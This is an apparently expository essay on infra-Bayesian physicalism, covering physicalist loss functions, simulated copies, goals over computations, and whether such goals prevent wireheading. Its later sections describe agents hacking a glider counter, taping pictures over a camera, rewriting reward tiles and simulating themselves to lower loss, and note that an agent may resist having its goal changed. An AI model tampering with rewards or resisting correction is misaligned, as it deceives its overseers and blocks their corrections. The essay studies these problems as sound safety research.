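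This affects what the agent does after a bad observation. Suppose we change the example so that a copy that sees 0 can reduce its loss from 0.8 to 0.5 by choosing b as its second action. If the universe also runs a copy that sees 1, the loss is 0.2 whatever the copy that sees 0 chooses. The agent still plans to choose b after seeing 0, but only because of hypotheses in which no copy sees 1.

Kosoy and Appel find this useful for handling hypotheses that predict a vast number of copies. If the universe runs the agent on every possible sequence of observations, some copy will do very well under almost any policy. Such a hypothesis can't be used to predict what the agent will see, and it has little influence on the agent's decisions. There are exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on the agent's actions, but Kosoy and Appel consider them contrived. Someone who believed in such a universe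 might object that the copies who see 0 are still badly off, and that a sensible goal would give them a reason to improve their own situation. Lphys gives them such a reason only through the other hypotheses.

### When the physicalist loss equals the Cartesian one

If the world consists of an agent and a separate environment, the new loss should agree with the old one. Corollaries 4.3 and 4.5 show that it does.

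The first covers causal environments, in which what the agent sees depends only on what it has already done and seen. Such an environment translates into a physicalist hypothesis whose physical states are the destinies and whose programs are the agent's responses to its histories. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, and each policy leads to the distribution over destinies that the environment would produce. By Corollary 4.3, the worst expected value of Lphys for a policy under this hypothesis equals the policy's expected Cartesian loss. For a set of environments, this worst value equals the policy's worst expected Cartesian loss over the set.

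In the two-step example, suppose the agent sees 1 with probability 0.6 after choosing a and 0.5 after choosing b. The Cartesian loss is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 for a policy that starts with a, and 0.5 for one that starts with b. The physicalist calculation gives the same numbers, for reasons that Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the second companion post of proofs, sets out in general:

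1. The physical state is a destiny d, so it rules out every policy that could not have led to d. In the worst case, α contains all the remaining policies. The transformed belief also allows smaller sets, but these can only lower the loss.
2. Every stage of d is an experienced history, because all the policies in α agree on the actions in d.
3. No other history is experienced. If a history departs from d at an observation, α contains policies that respond to it differently. If it departs at an action, the policies in α all chose the action in d instead.
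4. The minimum is therefore over the stages of d. The complete destiny has no other continuation, so Lphys = ℓ(d).

For the destiny a1b, for example, α contains the eight policies in the first row of the table, and Lphys is 0.2. The rest of Kosoy's proof shows that using the fair rule to restrict the belief to pairs that fit a policy gives the same expected loss as following that policy in the environment.

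This agreement depends on what the physical state records. The unreliable lamp raised the loss to 0.38 because two different responses could leave the same physical trace. That can't happen when the physical state is a whole destiny, because a destiny records each action the agent takes.

Corollary 4.5 adds the computer on which the agent can run other programs. The agent's observations may depend on the outputs of these programs, and it may be uncertain about those outputs. But its beliefs about the outputs must not depend on its policy, and the outputs must not rule out any policy in advance. The readings the agent expects from the computer must also be consistent with the outputs. Under these conditions, the physicalist and Cartesian losses are again equal.

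This case is difficult because the environment does not determine which of the computer's programs are realized. Kosoy and Appel show that the transformed belief lies between two extremes, one where the outputs of all these programs are manifest and one where none are. The agent's own responses are settled to the same extent at both extremes. Lphys depends on α only through those responses, so it has the same value at both extremes and the uncertainty does not affect it.

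Both corollaries compare losses under a given hypothesis, but they do not imply that a physicalist agent would give this hypothesis much weight. The translation has to refer to the agent's source code, so if the code is long, a simplicity prior gives the translated hypothesis a low weight. A physicalist agent would therefore need a lot of evidence to conclude that it is separate from its environment, much as an intelligent Cartesian agent would to accept physicalism. Kosoy and Appel suggest that measuring the length of each hypothesis relative to the agent's source code might make the two views roughly equally easy for a selfish agent to learn.

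### Simulations of what did not happen

The two losses can differ if the universe also runs the agent on a history that the real agent doesn't go through. Kosoy and Appel have in mind environments like Dai's coin toss, where the coin lands tails and a predictor simulates how the agent would have responded to heads. A selfish agent's loss covers every history on which its code runs, so the agent can incur the loss of the simulated history.

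Suppose we add a machine to the two-step example. If the agent starts with b, the machine simulates how the agent would have responded to the observation it did not get (1 if it saw 0, 0 if it saw 1) and records the answer. The real agent's chances are the same as before.

| First action | Cartesian loss | Physicalist loss |
|---|---|---|
| a, no simulation | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| b, with simulation | 0.5 | 0.2 |

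After b, at least one copy always sees 1, so the physicalist loss is 0.2 whatever the real agent sees. The Cartesian agent chooses a, while the physicalist agent chooses b only because of the machine, which does nothing for the agent outside the simulation.

Extra copies can lower the minimum but never raise it, so somebody could reward this agent by simulating it in pleasant circumstances but could not punish it by simulating it in unpleasant ones. In Dai's example, the simulated copy pays $100 while the real agent receives the prize. The real agent is better off, so the simulation doesn't affect the loss.

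Kosoy and Appel describe the discrepancy as an artifact and suggest two ways to avoid it. The first relies on the predictor ending its simulations early. A copy that stops early gets the loss of its worst continuation, so it may no longer be the best-off copy. Suppose the two-step agent has a third step, before which an alarm could sound and raise the loss to 1, though it never does. If the machine switches off each simulated copy before the third step, each copy gets a loss of 1. The real agent then determines the result, so the physicalist loss of b returns to 0.5 and the agent chooses a again. This works only if some continuation is bad enough. Without the alarm, a simulated copy that had seen 1 would still have a loss of 0.2 when it was switched off.

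The second suggestion is a loss function that counts only copies of the agent in "baseline reality", not those in a predictor's simulation. An agent with this loss function is no longer selfish in Kosoy and Appel's sense, because its loss depends on where its code runs. Its designer would also have to define baseline reality in terms of computations.

The discrepancy may not be a mistake. On the computationalist stance, the simulated copy's experience is as real as the original's, so an agent that cares about its own experience has some reason to count it. It seems harder to justify letting one brief simulation outweigh everything that happens to the real agent. That result comes from taking the minimum, not from the computationalist stance.

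### Quantum branches

A universe can also run several copies of an agent without anyone simulating it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies Lphys to an agent that measures a quantum system. The theory allows copies that observe different results to coexist. Corollary 4.3 does not apply in this case because the physical state is not a single destiny.

In the earlier qubit example, the agent's response to a given result is unrealized with probability at most 1/3, compared with 1/2 on the textbook account. Suppose one result gives a loss of 0.2 and the other 0.8, and the loss is also 0.8 if the agent sees neither. The physicalist loss is then at most 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the textbook loss is 0.5. The paper proves that the physicalist loss is at most the textbook loss for every policy. It describes the physicalist account as more optimistic because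 low-loss branches typically get more weight.

If the first measurement fixes the loss at every later step, the gap between the two accounts in average loss per step doesn't shrink however long the agent runs. But if the agent incurs a loss at each step and can always get from any state to any other with positive probability, the lowest achievable total losses on the two accounts differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. A policy that is best on one account is then also close to best on the other in the long run. This conclusion about policies holds even when the first measurement is irreversible, because the agent can't influence its result.

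Copies can also stop without being switched off. In this setting, the highest probability that no copy responds to a partial history can be lower than the highest probability that no copy completes any continuation of it. The paper loosely compares this to branches "disappearing". Lphys counts a copy in such a branch as one that stopped early.

### Which parts of the formula are choices

Kosoy and Appel call their definition somewhat arbitrary. Lphys obeys the monotonicity principle because a smaller α can only add experienced histories, but other formulas obey it too.

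One alternative is to add up a value for each copy. Kosoy told a reader of the original post that a sum over programs was possible, and that she and Appel had used the minimum because it seemed less extreme. For example, if each complete destiny contributes ℓ(d) − 1 to the loss, a copy that sees 1 contributes −0.8 and a copy that sees 0 contributes −0.2, for a total of −1. Adding the second copy lowers the loss under this rule but makes no difference under the minimum. Every contribution has to be zero or negative, since otherwise an extra copy could raise the loss.

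The sum is more extreme because enough mediocre lives can outweigh a good one. In an example with more possible observations, five copies with different histories, each contributing −0.2, would be better than a single copy that sees 1. The sum also has the earlier problem with near-copies. With the minimum, near-copies count only as much as the best of them.

The designer has less freedom in choosing the maximum over continuations. If a complete life gets its Cartesian loss, a selfish agent's loss for a life that stops early can't be lower than the loss of any complete life it might have become. The maximum is the smallest loss that satisfies this constraint, so the designer could only choose a higher one. The loss still depends on which destinies the designer includes in ℓ. Adding one terrible destiny raises the loss of every copy that stops while it is still a possible continuation, even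 if that destiny has zero probability under every hypothesis.

The 2021 theory does not allow averaging over copies, though an average may seem fairer than either rule. Adding a copy that sees 0 to a universe with a copy that sees 1 would raise the average loss from 0.2 to 0.5, and the monotonicity principle forbids the loss from rising when more facts become manifest. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this principle, which makes an average possible.

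## Loss functions for things the agent does not observe

A selfish agent's loss depends only on what happens to its own code, so that loss can't represent concern for a person in the next room. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists concern for unobserved things among the problems that physicalism solves automatically, because a physicalist agent's loss is not built on observations. Physicalism does make such concern possible, since the output of any program can affect the loss, but a designer still has to choose the programs and say which outputs are good. Kosoy and Appel show how to do this for a hidden state that the agent acts on and for a cellular automaton, and sketch an extension to diamonds.

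### Hidden states

The designer begins with a set S of states that the loss will be about, such as "warm" and "cold" for a room, and then supplies:

- a transition program T, which takes a state, the agent's action and a variable b, and outputs the next state
- an observation rule E, which gives the observation that goes with each state
- a loss for every complete sequence of actions, values of b, observations and states.

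The variable b, which Kosoy and Appel call nature's action, stands for anything else that affects the state. Like the agent's code G, T is on the list of programs behind Γ, so the universe may or may not run it on a given input.

A history that includes hidden states is admissible if it meets three conditions:

1. Its actions and observations form an experienced history, so the universe runs the agent's code at every step.
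2. Each observation is the one that E gives for the state.
3. Each state after the first is the output of T on the previous state, the action and b, in every member of α.

The loss has the same form as the selfish one, with admissible histories in place of experienced ones. Each admissible history gets the loss of its worst continuation, and the overall loss is the lowest of these values.

The thermometer from the first section is stuck at 20 degrees, so an agent whose loss depended on the reading had zero loss even in a freezing room. Suppose the agent's designer wants the room to be warm instead, and knows about the fault, so E gives a reading of 20 whether the room is warm or cold. The agent acts three times, and the room has a state after each of the first two actions. b records whether the window is shut, and T outputs "warm" if the heater is on and the window is shut, and "cold" otherwise.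 The loss is 0 if the last state is warm and 1 if it is cold. The universe runs the agent at every step.

| Agent's second action | Runs of T that the universe realizes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | T(cold, on, shut) = warm | 0 |
| Heater on | T(cold, on, open) = cold | 1 |
| Heater on | None | 1 |
| Heater off | T(cold, on, shut) = warm | 1 |

In the third row, the longest admissible history stops at the first state, and its worst continuation ends in a cold room. In the last row, somebody has simulated a room with the heater on, but the agent left its heater off, so the agent did not experience the simulated history. The thermometer reads 20 in all four rows and does not affect the loss.

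A mistake in E can do damage, however. Suppose the designer believes that the thermometer works, so E gives 20 for warm and 10 for cold, but the thermometer is stuck at 10. The agent turns on the heater with the window shut, and the room warms up. The reading of 10 fits only a cold room, and the universe has not run T with the output "cold", so no admissible history reaches the last state. The loss is 1, even though the room is warm. E is rather like a bridge rule in this respect. It does less harm than the earlier bridge rules because it is in the loss function, not the hypotheses, so it can't make strange laws of physics look simple.

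Kosoy and Appel also mention a version in which T takes only the state and b. The agent then influences the state only because, under its hypotheses, which runs of T the universe realizes depends on G's output. This version suits a goal about a system that doesn't include an agent.

### Patches of spacetime

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on an infinite grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted diagonally by one cell. Kosoy and Appel ask what loss function would suit an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. The agent's own world may consist of quantum fields, with the Game of Life serving only to define its goal.

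For each number of steps t, let T_t be the program that takes the states of the cells that can affect a given cell t steps later and outputs that cell's state at the later time. In the Game of Life, T_1 takes a 3 × 3 block and T_2 takes a 5 × 5 block. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a much larger t in its example, the color of one square after a million steps from a starting position that takes 12 gigabytes to describe.

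A complete history of the grid is infinite, so the construction uses finite patches of spacetime. A patch is a finite set of cells at particular times, with a state for each. It is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains its own past, meaning every earlier cell on which any of its cells depends.
2. Every member of α agrees that the programs T_t, applied to the earlier cells, give the later states in the patch.

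For example, a patch with one cell at step 2 must also contain 9 cells at step 1 and 25 at step 0, for 35 in all. The loss equals that of the best admissible patch, assuming the worst about every cell outside it. The agent's source code doesn't appear in either condition, so this goal, like "Alice's happiness", means the same thing for every agent that has it.

### A cell and its two neighbors

A simpler automaton has a single row of cells. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, and 0 otherwise (the XOR rule). Suppose the loss is 0 if a certain cell is 1 after one step, and 1 otherwise. The update program has four possible inputs and outputs one bit for each, so Γ has 2⁴ = 16 members.

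| What is manifest | Members of α | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1 |
| Input (1, 0) gives 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Input (1, 1) gives 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Input (1, 0) gives 1 and input (1, 1) gives 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output | 8 | 1 |

If the universe realizes the update on (1, 0), the patch where the neighbors are 1 and 0 and the cell updates to 1 is admissible, so the loss is 0. If the universe realizes no update, every admissible patch stops before the cell changes, and the cell becomes 0 in the worst continuation. In the last row, the two outputs are entangled, so neither is realized.

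The conditions don't restrict the starting cells, because those cells have no past. The loss can therefore use whichever starting pattern gives the best result, as long as the universe has computed what follows from it. A goal only about the starting pattern would be satisfied in every universe, so the designer has to define the loss in terms of later cells. The first hidden state in the previous construction is almost as unrestricted, but it must fit the agent's first observation.

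Whether the agent can reduce its loss depends on what it already believes about the update. If it is certain of the XOR rule, it counts every update as realized, so its loss is 0 whatever it does. If it has complete Knightian uncertainty about the outputs, it assumes all four are 0, and its loss is 1 whatever it does.

Partial knowledge gives the agent a reason to run the update. Suppose its hypothesis allows only universes in which the update gives 1 on at least one of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If nothing runs the update, the loss is 1, because neither input gives 1 in every member of α. Now suppose the agent runs the update on (1, 0) and displays the result. If the display shows 1, the loss is 0. If it shows 0, then (0, 1) must give 1 in every remaining member of α, and the loss is again 0. Since the loss is 0 in both cases, the agent runs the update.

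Longer histories require more programs. After two steps, a cell in this row is the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right, because the middle cell is counted twice and cancels out. If the three relevant starting cells are 1, 0 and 0, the two intermediate cells are 1 and 0, and the final cell is 1. For this patch to be admissible, the universe must realize the one-step update on (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the two-step update T_2 on (1, 0). A computer that works one step at a time never runs T_2, but the output of T_2 is still manifest if the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that T_2 always agrees with two single steps. Without that fact, the patch is not admissible, even though the computer has calculated every cell in it.

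### Why a second glider adds nothing

The conditions on a patch depend on the pattern around each cell but not on where the cell is. One realized update can therefore count for several cells, which is odd for an agent that is supposed to want many gliders. Suppose the loss is the number of cells that fail to become 1, out of three widely spaced cells in the row. A single realized update on (1, 0) reduces the loss to 0, because an admissible patch can have neighbors 1 and 0 around each of the three cells, and all three then depend on the same run of the same program.

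Similarly, once the universe has computed the flight of one glider, a patch with a million such gliders is also admissible, provided they are too far apart to interact. The agent therefore has no reason to make a second identical glider. This fits the rule that exact copies count once, but the formula so defined doesn't describe an agent that maximizes the number of gliders. A designer could fix this by using a finite grid and a program T that takes the whole grid as input, as the hidden-state construction does. A grid with two gliders would then be a different computation from a grid with one, and the universe would have to run it separately.

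Goals about absence cause another problem. An agent might want no gliders anywhere on an infinite grid. Every finite patch leaves room for a glider outside it, and the continuation beyond the patch doesn't have to obey the rules of the Game of Life. The worst continuation therefore always contains a glider, so the loss is 1 whatever the agent does. The construction does work for goals that a finite patch can secure. A computer simulation can secure those goals as well as anything else can, so the agent might take a shortcut by running one.

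### Diamonds

Like a cellular automaton, a theory of physics has states and a rule for how they change, so Kosoy and Appel suggest treating the diamonds of their earlier example in the same way as gliders. The designer first chooses a theory that defines "diamond". A possible history then counts as real if the universe realizes the computation that simulates the theory from that history's starting state. The loss depends on how much diamond the best of these real histories contains.

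The designer could start from classical physics and define diamond by properties such as hardness and transparency, or start from quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions may cover the same stones in our universe but different ones elsewhere. Kosoy and Appel compare this to "twin Earth", Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the liquid in the rivers ordinarily seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. If a twin Earth had a crystal that passed every jeweler's test but contained no carbon, an agent with a suitable classical definition would want more of it, while an agent with the molecular definition would not. Kosoy and Appel consider neither definition more correct than the other. That seems right, but it means the designer is deciding what the agent wants in worlds the designer may never have thought about.

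The theory will usually also be incomplete. Classical mechanics, for example, does not determine when a radioactive atom decays. Kosoy and Appel fill such gaps with Knightian uncertainty, which leaves the evolution of the "automaton" underspecified. The variable b from the hidden-state construction can stand for whatever the theory leaves open. T then gives the next state for each value of b, and a history counts if the universe realizes T on the values that the history contains.

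These gaps make the goal easier to satisfy, because the loss depends on the best history that the universe realizes. In the extreme case, the theory leaves everything open, and T just copies b into the next state. An agent that knows this is certain of every output without running T, so it counts all histories as realized, including one in which the whole world is diamond. But if a theory is too definite and specifies details that the real world doesn't match, real diamonds may not realize its program, as in the earlier example of the classical program and the paperclip factory. The designer therefore needs a theory that real diamonds realize but little else does.

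### A theory of people

Kosoy and Appel think that human preferences are not very different from a diamond maximizer's. Most of what people value involves other people and their relationships, so a person's loss function might refer to a "theory of people" implicit in the brain instead of a theory of physics. On AXRP, Kosoy described a selfish agent that wants the universe to run its own code with an input describing a nice bath and tasty food. Filan suggested that a more generous agent would want the universe to run programs that simulate other people enjoying the same things, and Kosoy agreed that the programs could represent other people.

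In the terms of the earlier constructions, a state might record what each person believes, feels and wants. T would specify how people respond to each other, and b would cover things outside the theory, such as illness and the weather. The suggestion has some intuitive appeal because people cared about their friends before anyone knew about atoms, and continued to care about them after learning about atoms.

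But an implicit theory of people is rough, and a designer would face the same trade-off as with diamonds. Suppose a man's theory of his sister implies that she will laugh at a certain joke, but she sighs. Then her brain has not realized the program in his theory. A theory that left her reaction open would fit her better, but it would also fit a crude imitation of her. The case also differs from diamonds in a way the formula does not capture, because the man normally revises his theory when his sister surprises him and goes on caring about her. An agent with a fixed T would instead keep wanting the universe to run the person it had expected. The suggestion is a plausible account of what people's values refer to, but it leaves out how those values adjust as people learn about each other.

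### Theories that involve chance

Kosoy and Appel left open how to handle a stochastic theory of physics, which gives only probabilities for the next state. The constructions above require every member of α to agree on T's output, but a stochastic theory doesn't determine a single next state. For example, if a seed crystal grows at each step with probability 1/1,000, the theory doesn't determine whether it will grow at the next step.

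One could put the chance into b, so that T determines whether the crystal grows given a random draw. Some later work handles chance similarly for other purposes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives, as an example of a computation, the answer that a particular version of ChatGPT would give to a question if its random bits were all 0. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* considers an agent that chooses its actions at random, and suggests treating the source of the randomness, such as a quantum coin, as part of the environment.

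For a goal about crystals, though, this approach ignores the crystal's 1/1,000 chance of growing at each step. A simulator could supply favorable draws every time, and the result would count as a real history of the theory. Growing 100 times in a row would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ under the theory, but the loss function would treat that history like any other.

T could also output the probability itself, but a world in which crystals grow at the right rate depends only weakly on that number. Suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.6, and the probability affects the physical world only through whether one crystal grows. The two distributions overlap by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so T is unrealized with probability up to 0.9. A computer that printed the number would realize T completely without growing any crystals.

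The nearest later work is *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, where probabilities come from the Born rule, which converts a quantum state into probabilities for measurement results. But these probabilities are part of the agent's hypothesis, and the agent's loss is still the selfish one, which does not refer to any theory of physics. Because the quantum state evolves deterministically in that paper, a designer might have T compute the state and let the loss average the amount of diamond over the Born probabilities, but the paper deals only with selfish agents. The 2025 revision, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap and does not include stochastic theories in its plans for future research.

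## Whether goals over computations prevent wireheading

An agent whose loss depends on a thermometer reading can get a low loss by holding a match under the bulb while the room stays freezing. Researchers call this wireheading, which means getting a good score by corrupting the channel that reports success instead of achieving what the designer intended. The name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their brains through an electrode. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the rats became so addicted to the button that they forgot to eat and sleep.

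A loss about the room itself gives the agent no reason to heat the bulb. Physicalist agents can have a loss like this, but so can some Cartesian agents, and a physicalist agent can also have a selfish loss. The protection might therefore come mostly from the choice of loss, not from physicalism.

### Why a reward-seeking agent would tamper

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modeled closely on AIXI that can change their own inputs, an ability they call the "delusion box". The agent's code is also part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compared agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. *delusion box*, an entry on LessWrong, explains why a reward-seeking agent would use the box. Its utility depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them with whatever input indicates the highest reward,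 regardless of what happened outside. An agent that seeks accurate predictions also has a reason to use the box, because an input that never changes is easy to predict, but an agent that seeks knowledge does not, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

AIXI's reward comes from outside it, so AIXI can tamper with the source of its reward but not with its own workings. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) start from AIXI and describe a range of agents partly embedded in their environment. They classify the ways these agents could wirehead and demonstrate the results in simulation.

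Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, and tampering with the information that the function receives. They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two tiles control how much reward the agent gets for rocks and for diamonds. The best policy for an ordinary reward-seeking agent is to step on the tiles until both rewards are positive, then collect both rocks and diamonds. In the other version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It covers its view of all four tiles with pictures and walks to the goal area.

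Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent might get around most defenses. They look instead for agents with no motive to tamper. In their analysis, an agent has a motive to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Several remedies keep tampering from increasing the agent's reward, but the agent still pictures itself as separate from the world.

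### Remedies that do not need physicalism

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should learn a model of the environment from its observations, and that its utility should be a function of the model's state. The agent then gains nothing by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, because it believes that they are pictures. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes this as the natural way to avoid wireheading, but warns that a wrong model can cause much simpler disasters, as when a person mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

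Even an accurate model can cause trouble if the utility function doesn't match the way the model encodes states. Suppose the model stores 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training changes the encoding to (0.1, 0.9). A utility function written for the old encoding now encourages the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. This is a small example of an ontological crisis. Everitt and colleagues add that training a model to predict observations doesn't push it to represent progress on a task unless some possible observation would reveal that progress. Such a model could leave out the contents of the sealed box in the earlier discussion of de Blanc's method.

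Daniel Dewey's value learning, from 2011, makes the agent uncertain about which utility function is correct. The agent weights many candidates by their probability given the evidence. Everitt and colleagues analyze a similar approach, in which the agent tries to optimize the reward function its user intends and treats what the user does and says as evidence about it. Forging the evidence doesn't change what the user intended, so an agent that understands this has no reason to do it. On the grid, the agent first goes to the user, learns that diamonds are the goal, and then collects them.

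The weak point is the rule that connects the evidence to the user's intentions. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from experience. One common rule assumes that the user acts more or less rationally, which fits poorly when the agent has corrupted the data. With the wrong rule, the agent might also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. And an agent that wants to know more about its user's preferences could forcibly interrogate the user.

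Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He had the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function would not make those futures look better. But an agent that expects a new function to change its later behavior has a reason to keep the old one. On the grid, suppose the initial function rewards rocks by mistake, and a visit to the user would correct it. The agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and ends up gathering diamonds.

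Judging outcomes by the current reward function protects only the function itself from tampering. If the function takes camera images as input, the agent can still get reward by showing the camera a picture, so the designer has to add another remedy, such as Hibbard's. The motive to tamper with the function can also return if other people can read it, because the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an agent with a combined design has no motive to tamper with either the function or its input. The design does not help with choosing a good reward function.

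### A counter that the agent can hack

An example shows how the physicalist answer compares. Suppose a museum has a wall of lamps, one for each cell of a finite grid. The lamps follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A camera and a counting program send the agent the number of gliders on the wall after a million steps, capped at ten. The agent knows a starting pattern that produces ten gliders, along with debris whose arrangement it can't predict. There is a 20 per cent chance that a fuse will blow before the wall starts, in which case the counter will show 0.

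The loss is 1 − n/10. For a selfish agent, n is the number on the counter. For an agent that wants gliders, n is the number of gliders at the end of the best run of Life that the universe realizes. This uses the whole-grid version of the glider loss from the previous section, so ten gliders count for more than one. The table gives the expected loss for each plan.

| Plan | Cartesian loss over readings | Selfish physicalist loss | Loss over realized gliders |
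|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start the wall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hack the counter to show 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run Life on a laptop in a cupboard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulate itself reading 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that wants gliders gains nothing from the hack. The hacked counter would show 10 whatever the final grid looked like, so the physical world would not determine that grid. No run of Life would then be realized, and the loss would be 1. The agent would rather keep the counter accurate, because it could then learn from a reading of 0 that the fuse had blown.

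The selfish physicalist agent hacks the counter for the same reason the Cartesian agent does. Its loss, Lphys, depends on the histories on which its code runs, and a history that ends with a reading of 10 is good however the reading came about. Physicalism alone therefore does not prevent wireheading.

Defining goals over computations also adds a way to wirehead. A selfish physicalist agent can leave the counter alone and use the laptop to run its own code with a reading of 10 as input. Lphys uses the copy that fares best, so if the simulated history counts as experienced, the loss is 0 even though the real agent sees a reading of 0. A Cartesian agent has no reason to do this. Kosoy and Appel accept that a selfish physicalist agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation.

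Hibbard's agent would also refuse to hack the counter, because the wall would still be dark in its model. Both agents are protected because their goals refer to something other than observations. Physicalism adds a fixed domain for the goal, so the utility function doesn't have to interpret a model's internal states, which training may rearrange. The designer still has to write the program for Life correctly, but only once.

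The agent could also try to edit the loss function in its own memory. The theory compares policies by the original L, so replacing L with a constant 0 gains nothing if doing so leads to fewer gliders. This is Schmidhuber's remedy in another form, and it has the same drawback. If the museum decides it prefers a different pattern, an agent that wants gliders has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

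### Running the valued computation cheaply

In the table, the best plan for the agent that wants gliders is to leave the wall dark and run Life on a laptop in a cupboard. The laptop's memory depends on the final grid, so the run is realized, and there is no fuse to blow. If the agent has enough memory to work through the million steps itself, it may not need the laptop, because its own memory is also part of the physical world.

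For gliders, this seems to be a success, because a glider is a pattern in a computation, and one on a laptop is as much a glider as one made of lamps. The agent hasn't corrupted any channel or deceived anyone. If the museum's staff wanted visitors to see a bright wall, they gave the agent the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues treat such mistakes as a different problem from tampering, since an agent can exploit a badly chosen reward function without interfering with it. The two problems need different remedies, since no amount of protection for the counter would have lit up the wall.

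Kosoy would presumably agree, since she told Filan that a computationalist sees no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Kosoy and Appel also consider an AI that pursues the physicalist version of a user's goal about a cellular automaton. They expect the result to be close to the best for the user in all probable scenarios. The exceptions they list come from the monotonicity principle, though they warn that they may have overlooked others. They do not list simulations that take few resources as an exception, which is consistent with their view that value belongs to computations.

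The answer is less reassuring when the goal is about a particular person. Suppose the loss falls when the universe runs Alice's program on pleasant experiences, and it depends only on her best-off copy. The easiest plan might be to run a copy of her in a delusion box, a computer that feeds it pleasant inputs, and ignore the original Alice. If minds are computations, the copy's happiness is real, so the agent has achieved something of value, but it hasn't helped the Alice who asked for help. It would be odd to call this a success just because the agent left its sensors alone.

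A designer can make the shortcut harder by asking for a larger computation. In the museum example, the goal could be a run of Life together with visitors who watch it and talk about it afterwards. A laptop would then have to simulate the visitors as well, which might take more resources than opening the museum. However, a more detailed program is also harder for the real museum to match, as with the paperclip factory earlier. Extra detail can therefore make the simulation more attractive, unless the loss allows small errors.

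Kosoy and Appel's idea of counting only copies in "baseline reality" would address the problem more directly. In the museum example, the designer might count a run of Life only if certain visitors' responses depend on it. The run on the laptop in the cupboard would no longer count, but a run on a laptop that also simulates those visitors still could. To exclude that run too, the designer would need to identify the real visitors by the computations around them, and a big enough simulation could include those computations as well.

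In the 2021 theory, no permitted loss function can rank the real museum above a simulation that makes manifest every fact the museum would. The simulation may also make other facts manifest, such as the outputs of the simulator's operating system, so its α is the same as the museum's or smaller. Under the monotonicity principle, the loss cannot rise when α shrinks. Without the principle, a designer could penalize the extra computations, but would have to know which ones indicate a simulation.

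### A badly specified program

A loss over computations can still allow wireheading if the designer chooses the wrong program. Suppose the museum's engineers write the loss in terms of the counting program instead of the program for Life, so that the loss is 0 if the universe runs the counting program on an image with ten gliders. The agent can draw ten gliders on a sheet of paper, photograph it and run the counting program on the photograph. The program does run and output 10, so the loss is 0. This loss is defined on pairs (y, α), like every physicalist loss, but it has the same fault as a loss over readings.

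Smaller mistakes can be just as damaging. If the engineers mistype the rule so that a dead cell also comes alive with six live neighbors, the agent will run a different automaton. It may discover that the engineers had another rule in mind, but its loss gives it no reason to switch to the intended one. Value learning is meant for this situation, because an agent uncertain about its goal has a reason to ask. Kosoy's later proposals also have the AI infer its user's goal, but without a channel through which the user reports it.

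### False beliefs about what is realized

The agent calculates its loss from its hypotheses, so it can be wrong about whether a program is running. Suppose it can buy a laptop with Life already installed. It gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that the laptop runs Life correctly, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the seller installed an animation drawn by eye. (A recording of a real run would be good enough, because the recording depends on the final grid.) The expected loss of buying the laptop is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is lower than the 0.2 for starting the wall. If the seller is cheating, the agent ends up with a convincing animation but no realized run.

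This differs from wireheading because the agent has no motive to cause the error. The theory fixes the weights of the hypotheses before comparing policies, so a plan to destroy the evidence of fraud would leave the second hypothesis's weight at 0.1 and the loss under it at 1. The agent has a motive to check a few cells of the animation against the rule if checking takes little effort and it can still start the wall afterwards. Other people may still profit from deceiving the agent, as the seller does.

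Errors in the agent's mathematical beliefs are riskier, because they can remove its motive to act. Suppose the engineers give the agent a prior that is certain of the final grid for every starting pattern. As with the XOR rule in the previous section, every run then counts as realized, so the agent has a loss of 0 under every plan. It leaves the wall dark and the laptop switched off, and no experiment will change its beliefs, because none of its hypotheses allows any other grid.

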